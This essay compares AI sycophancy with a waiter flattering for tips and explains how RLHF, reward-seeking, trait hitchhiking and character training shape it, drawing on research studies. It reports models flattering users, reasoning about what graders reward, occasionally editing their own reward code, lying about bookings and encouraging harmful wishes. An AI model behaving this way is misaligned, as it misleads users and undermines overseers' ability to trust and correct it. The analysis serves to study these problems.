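A waiter who flatters for tips has a reason to stop once the tips stop, but the version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025 continued until OpenAI intervened, even though it gained nothing from those conversations. Some differences between tips and training rewards make sycophancy more likely than the comparison with tipping would suggest, while others make it less likely.

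### Reward changes the model instead of paying it

A waiter already wants money when he starts the job. He can spend the tip, and the hope of another affects how he serves the next table. A dishonest waiter would take the tip without serving anyone if he found a way.

In RLHF, the reward is only a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the model. The model receives nothing it could save or spend. When people use the model after training, its responses usually aren't scored.

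Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that trained models do not, in general, aim at reward. They think reward strengthens whatever processes produced the rewarded behaviour. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot does not need to know about the button for this to happen. Even a robot that understood the button might leave it alone, because pressing it would not put any rubbish in the bin.

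Selecting models for high reward doesn't necessarily produce models that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training game is always the only red object, training favours trying to reach red objects as much as trying to earn reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people don't organise their lives around having as many as possible.

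On this view, a sycophantic model has a habit of agreeing but no interest in approval. The model can keep agreeing after its developer stops collecting thumbs ratings, because earlier ratings shaped it, whereas a waiter loses his motive as soon as the owner abolishes tipping. A model with only a habit would also need more training to learn a new way to please users, while a waiter who wants money can think of one for a diner he has never met.

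The argument is weaker for language models than for robots. It originally assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward while training was forming its goals, but language models have learned about graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader will probably like this" can therefore appear in a model's reasoning by chance. If a high score follows, training can make such thoughts more common.

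### Whether models come to seek reward

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the conclusion. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, although it has no concept of reward. If a model considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because a grader might notice, it is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

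Sycophancy can arise either way, and the user sees the same compliment. The two kinds of model would behave differently when the grader's preferences changed, because a reward-seeking model could adapt as soon as it had information about the change.

In tests by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 followed their beliefs about the grader more closely than earlier ones. The researchers suggest this is because working out what the grader wants earns reward under almost any reward function. A narrower habit, such as praising poems, is useful only when someone submits a poem.

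*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training conversations. If they are all about poems, a habit of praising poems and a habit of working out what the grader rewards each have 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the conversations are split equally among 100 kinds of task, praising poems has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

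Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is relevant to commercial developers because they train on a very wide range of tasks, but it doesn't establish how far any particular commercial model has moved in that direction.

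However, one result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. One attempt, made during a training course, can't overturn the earlier result, and the two models' training may have differed in length or variety.

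Models also rarely tamper with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models on a series of tasks that began with flattering users' political views and ended with a chance to edit the code that calculated their reward. The models edited it in well under 1 per cent of trials. A worker who could set his own tips would probably do so more often.

### Flattery that nobody meant to reward

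A waiter usually has some idea of what a diner was tipping for. A learning algorithm that receives one score for a whole answer makes the whole answer more likely, including parts that had nothing to do with the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the resulting changes follow the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

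*change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the weight that training gives to each answer, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to get more weight. If *z* is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and *w* is *e^(βr)*, the equation becomes the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for the change in agreement. The covariance is the same whether agreement caused the higher scores or only accompanied them.

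Suppose an automatic checker rewards correct computer code and ignores everything else. Before training, 30 per cent of a model's answers include a compliment. Those answers contain correct code 60 per cent of the time, and the others 45 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model gives more compliments on easier variants of a task. If training eliminates the incorrect answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions, the share of answers with a compliment will rise to 36 per cent, even though no person approved of the flattery.

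Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same request. The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes in traits. Hitchhiking can also make flattery rarer, if blunt answers happen to be the correct ones. In the coding example, hitchhiking stops once every answer is correct, whereas a reward for flattery itself would keep making flattery more common. Hitchhiking is therefore a source of sycophancy that the waiter lacks, but probably a weaker one than approval.

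### What happens when a user promises a tip

Some people promise an AI money when they make a request, hoping for a better answer. A promised tip resembles a waiter's pay more than a training score does, but it seems to do little to improve the answer.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Promising money in the prompt for each correct answer made no detectable difference, and neither did asking the model to behave like a human participant.

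On some tasks a promise could not have improved the results, because every model already got every sum right. But the models solved only 25 per cent of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly in only 27 per cent of attempts, so they had plenty of room to improve. However, the researchers limited each answer, including the model's reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), which would have prevented a promised payment from making the reasoning much longer. Meincke and colleagues (2025) likewise found that offering a tip generally made no significant difference to models' scores on difficult tests, although it could raise or lower performance on individual questions.

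Promises of money can still change what a model chooses. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues told five models that successfully completing a task would earn them $1,000. The models then rated their own motivation higher and chose that task more often when offered two, but their work did not consistently improve. Telling them a task was meaningless had a more reliable effect, making their answers shorter and worse.

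A likely explanation is that the models imitate people. In the text they learned from, people prefer work that pays and put little effort into work they consider pointless, so a mention of money can prompt the same behavior in the models even though nobody will pay. Nahum and colleagues don't treat the models' reports of motivation as evidence of inner experience.

A promised tip also doesn't change the model itself, so the next user gets the same model whether or not the last one offered $1,000. The hearts in Meta's experiment, by contrast, changed how the model answered people who had never given one. So even if promising money has no effect on a model's answers, rewarding flattery in training may still make them more flattering.

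### Comparisons have no customary floor

A waitress who tells a diner that the fish isn't good tonight will probably still get close to the usual tip, because most of a tip follows custom. This gives honest servers some protection, but an honest AI answer has none when it is compared with another answer, because one wins and the other loses. The standard formula for reward models uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

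Some learning algorithms make small differences matter even more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a language model, explains that GRPO makes the model more or less likely to give an answer in proportion to the answer's normalised advantage. The normalised advantage is how many standard deviations the answer's score lies above or below the average for the same request.

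| Scores of four answers to one request | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.73 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7.1 | 7.025 | 0.043 | 1.73 |

In this invented example, training reinforces an answer that wins by a tenth of a point as strongly as one that wins by six points. If the fourth answer in the second row scored higher only because it opened with a compliment, training would reinforce the compliment as strongly as a much better answer in the first row. By contrast, a tip of 20.1 per cent instead of 20 would hardly affect a waiter's behaviour.

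Random differences in scores largely cancel out over many requests, but a slight, consistent preference for agreement or accuracy does not. Without a floor, training therefore follows raters' preferences more closely than a waiter follows his diners'. This makes sycophancy more likely only on subjects where raters lean towards agreement. Developers can reduce the effect by not dividing by the standard deviation.

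### What it costs to approve

A diner who tips a flattering server 22 per cent instead of 18 on a $50 bill pays $2 more, which gives him at least a small reason to ask whether the server earned it. A user who rewards a flattering chatbot with a thumbs-up only has to tap once, so he doesn't have that financial reason.

Free ratings also make it easier to complain. A diner who leaves no tip breaks a social norm in front of the waiter who loses the money, while a user can give a thumbs-down without embarrassing anyone. Users who notice and dislike flattery can therefore punish a chatbot more readily than diners can punish a waiter. Free approval matters most when users don't notice the flattery.

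Judging an answer properly still takes time. Someone can approve of a chatbot's legal advice in a second but might need an hour to find out whether it is right. The same applies to paid raters, whose time adds to the cost of training. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates, ten minutes of checking would add about $5 to $15 to the cost of each comparison, or roughly $0.5 million to $1.5 million for 100,000 comparisons.

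Quick ratings probably favour qualities people notice at a glance, such as a friendly tone, confidence and agreement. They would therefore encourage sycophancy more than tipping does, though this argument is based on how people plausibly behave, not on a direct test. Researchers could charge some users a few cents for each thumbs-up and see whether they became less generous towards flattering answers.

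### When the rater is not the person served

Unlike a diner, who eats the meal he judges, a paid rater who compares two answers about a stranger's chest pain won't follow the advice in either.

The distance between rater and user should reduce the reward for personal flattery, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it makes training less sycophantic. But the rater knows less than the user. If a woman writes that she has tried everything to make peace with her sister, she may have some idea whether that is true. The rater has only her message, so an answer that accepts her account may look considerate.

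Developers can choose their raters, which restaurant owners can't do with diners. They can pay doctors to compare medical answers and programmers to compare code, so that the reward depends on more of the work's quality. Expert raters are the clearest case in which AI training should produce less sycophancy than tipping. Thumbs ratings from users don't have this advantage, so they closely resemble tips.

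### One model serves everyone

Each waiter in a restaurant has their own habits. If one flatters too much, only that waiter's customers are affected, and the owner can compare those tables with the others. A chatbot's users may all talk to the same model, so a habit that some of them reward can affect the rest.

Suppose 70 per cent of ratings come from casual companionship, where agreeing answers score 0.3 points higher than correcting ones. The other 30 per cent come from medical questions, where agreeing answers score 0.4 points lower. Averaged over all ratings, agreeing answers score 0.09 points higher. The table shows what would happen at *β* = 8 to a model that began by agreeing with false beliefs 30 per cent of the time.

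| How the model treats the two subjects | Agreement in companionship | Agreement on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a separate habit for each | 83% | 2% |
| Learns one habit for both | 47% | 47% |

The people who rated medical answers preferred to be corrected, but the ratings for companionship outweighed theirs. Because the model learned one habit for all users, people with medical questions get more agreement than they did before training.

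Real models fall between the two rows. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on advice conversations also began to lie about bookings. Yet the model that learned to encourage the harmful wishes of 2 per cent of therapy users kept giving the others appropriate advice. A habit seems to spread from one situation to another unless ratings reward the model for treating them differently.

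Faults are also easier to repair when all users share one model. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas a restaurant owner would have to persuade each waiter to change.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

Sycophancy can also come from imitation. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, where people often talk to others who share their views. When someone states an opinion, the next comment may well agree, so a model can learn to agree by learning to predict such conversations, before anyone has rated its answers.

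In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared models that had been through different amounts of RLHF, including none, and found similar levels of sycophancy in all of them. They suggested that models learned the tendency from conversations between like-minded people, and that RLHF did not remove it and might encourage models to keep it. Wei and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, also found substantial sycophancy in large models before any RLHF. It increased when the models were trained on example answers, which involves no reward.

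Other models don't fit this pattern. On one of the same tests, some of OpenAI's older models showed little sycophancy when trained only to predict text, and some later versions trained on example answers showed a good deal. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that some kinds of sycophancy then increased. They pointed out that if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it.

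Comparisons of models before and after RLHF have also become harder to interpret. Text collected since about 2023 includes many conversations with ChatGPT, and a new model trained on it may learn flattery that RLHF produced in an older model. RLHF may therefore have contributed to sycophancy even in a model that has never had RLHF itself.

Imitation and approval can work together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites recent industry reports that most behaviours relevant to safety are already in place before reinforcement learning. Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour at that stage does help to predict how it will behave later, but that reinforcement learning can change dramatically how common each behaviour is. Their formula for how much weight a behaviour gains in each batch of training is

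*κη · π · Ā*

where *π* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, *Ā* is the average advantage of those answers, and *κη* is a constant that depends on the training method. Predictions that combined a behaviour's starting share with its advantage under the reward were more accurate than predictions from the starting share alone.

A behaviour that is already common therefore spreads faster than a rare one. If agreeing answers always score higher than the alternatives by the same amount, their share grows about 21 times as fast when they make up 30 per cent of answers as when they make up 1 per cent. A model can reach 30 per cent through imitation, and whether that share then grows or shrinks depends on evaluators' approval.

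Like models, new waiters start with existing habits, since most people learn to compliment others long before their first shift. But a restaurant can see how a waiter behaves after tipping ends, while a model's developers can't easily remove what it learned from human text. Sycophancy is therefore more likely than the tipping comparison implies, and better rewards may have to reduce a model's existing tendency to agree as well as avoid strengthening it.

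### Professional standards and character training

Many waiters would refuse to lie to a diner for a few extra dollars, and a manager can forbid it. Developers can give a model similar instructions in a system prompt, and the accuracy-first prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues tried sharply reduced sycophancy. Developers can also train a model towards a particular character, which is closer to giving a waiter professional standards.

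In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that explains how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. The company uses this document in training. Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people, be sycophantic or encourage reliance that doesn't serve their real interests. It also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position.

A written standard matters only if training makes the model follow it in situations the training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved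 test scores but not results on separate audits.

The last result resembles the problem with banning free wine, since a rule against one favour does not prevent the others. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalize better than drilling particular cases. However, the test measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, not flattery, and a model may not treat flattery as an ethical question.

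OpenAI has tried rewarding good character directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits including truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They tested the models on more than 50 other benchmarks and found gains on over 80 per cent of them. The approach still depends on a grader, so a model might learn to look truthful in cases where the grader can't tell whether it is.

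Character training also has to withstand any rewards given during or after it. The Llama model in Williams and colleagues' experiments had already had safety training, but a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings began to undo it. Even a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs at first may not stay that way. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a 0.5-point advantage for agreement at *β* = 8 raises agreement with false beliefs from 1 to 36 per cent. If the developer keeps rewarding frankness during later training, and this narrows the advantage to 0.1 points, agreement rises to only about 2 per cent.
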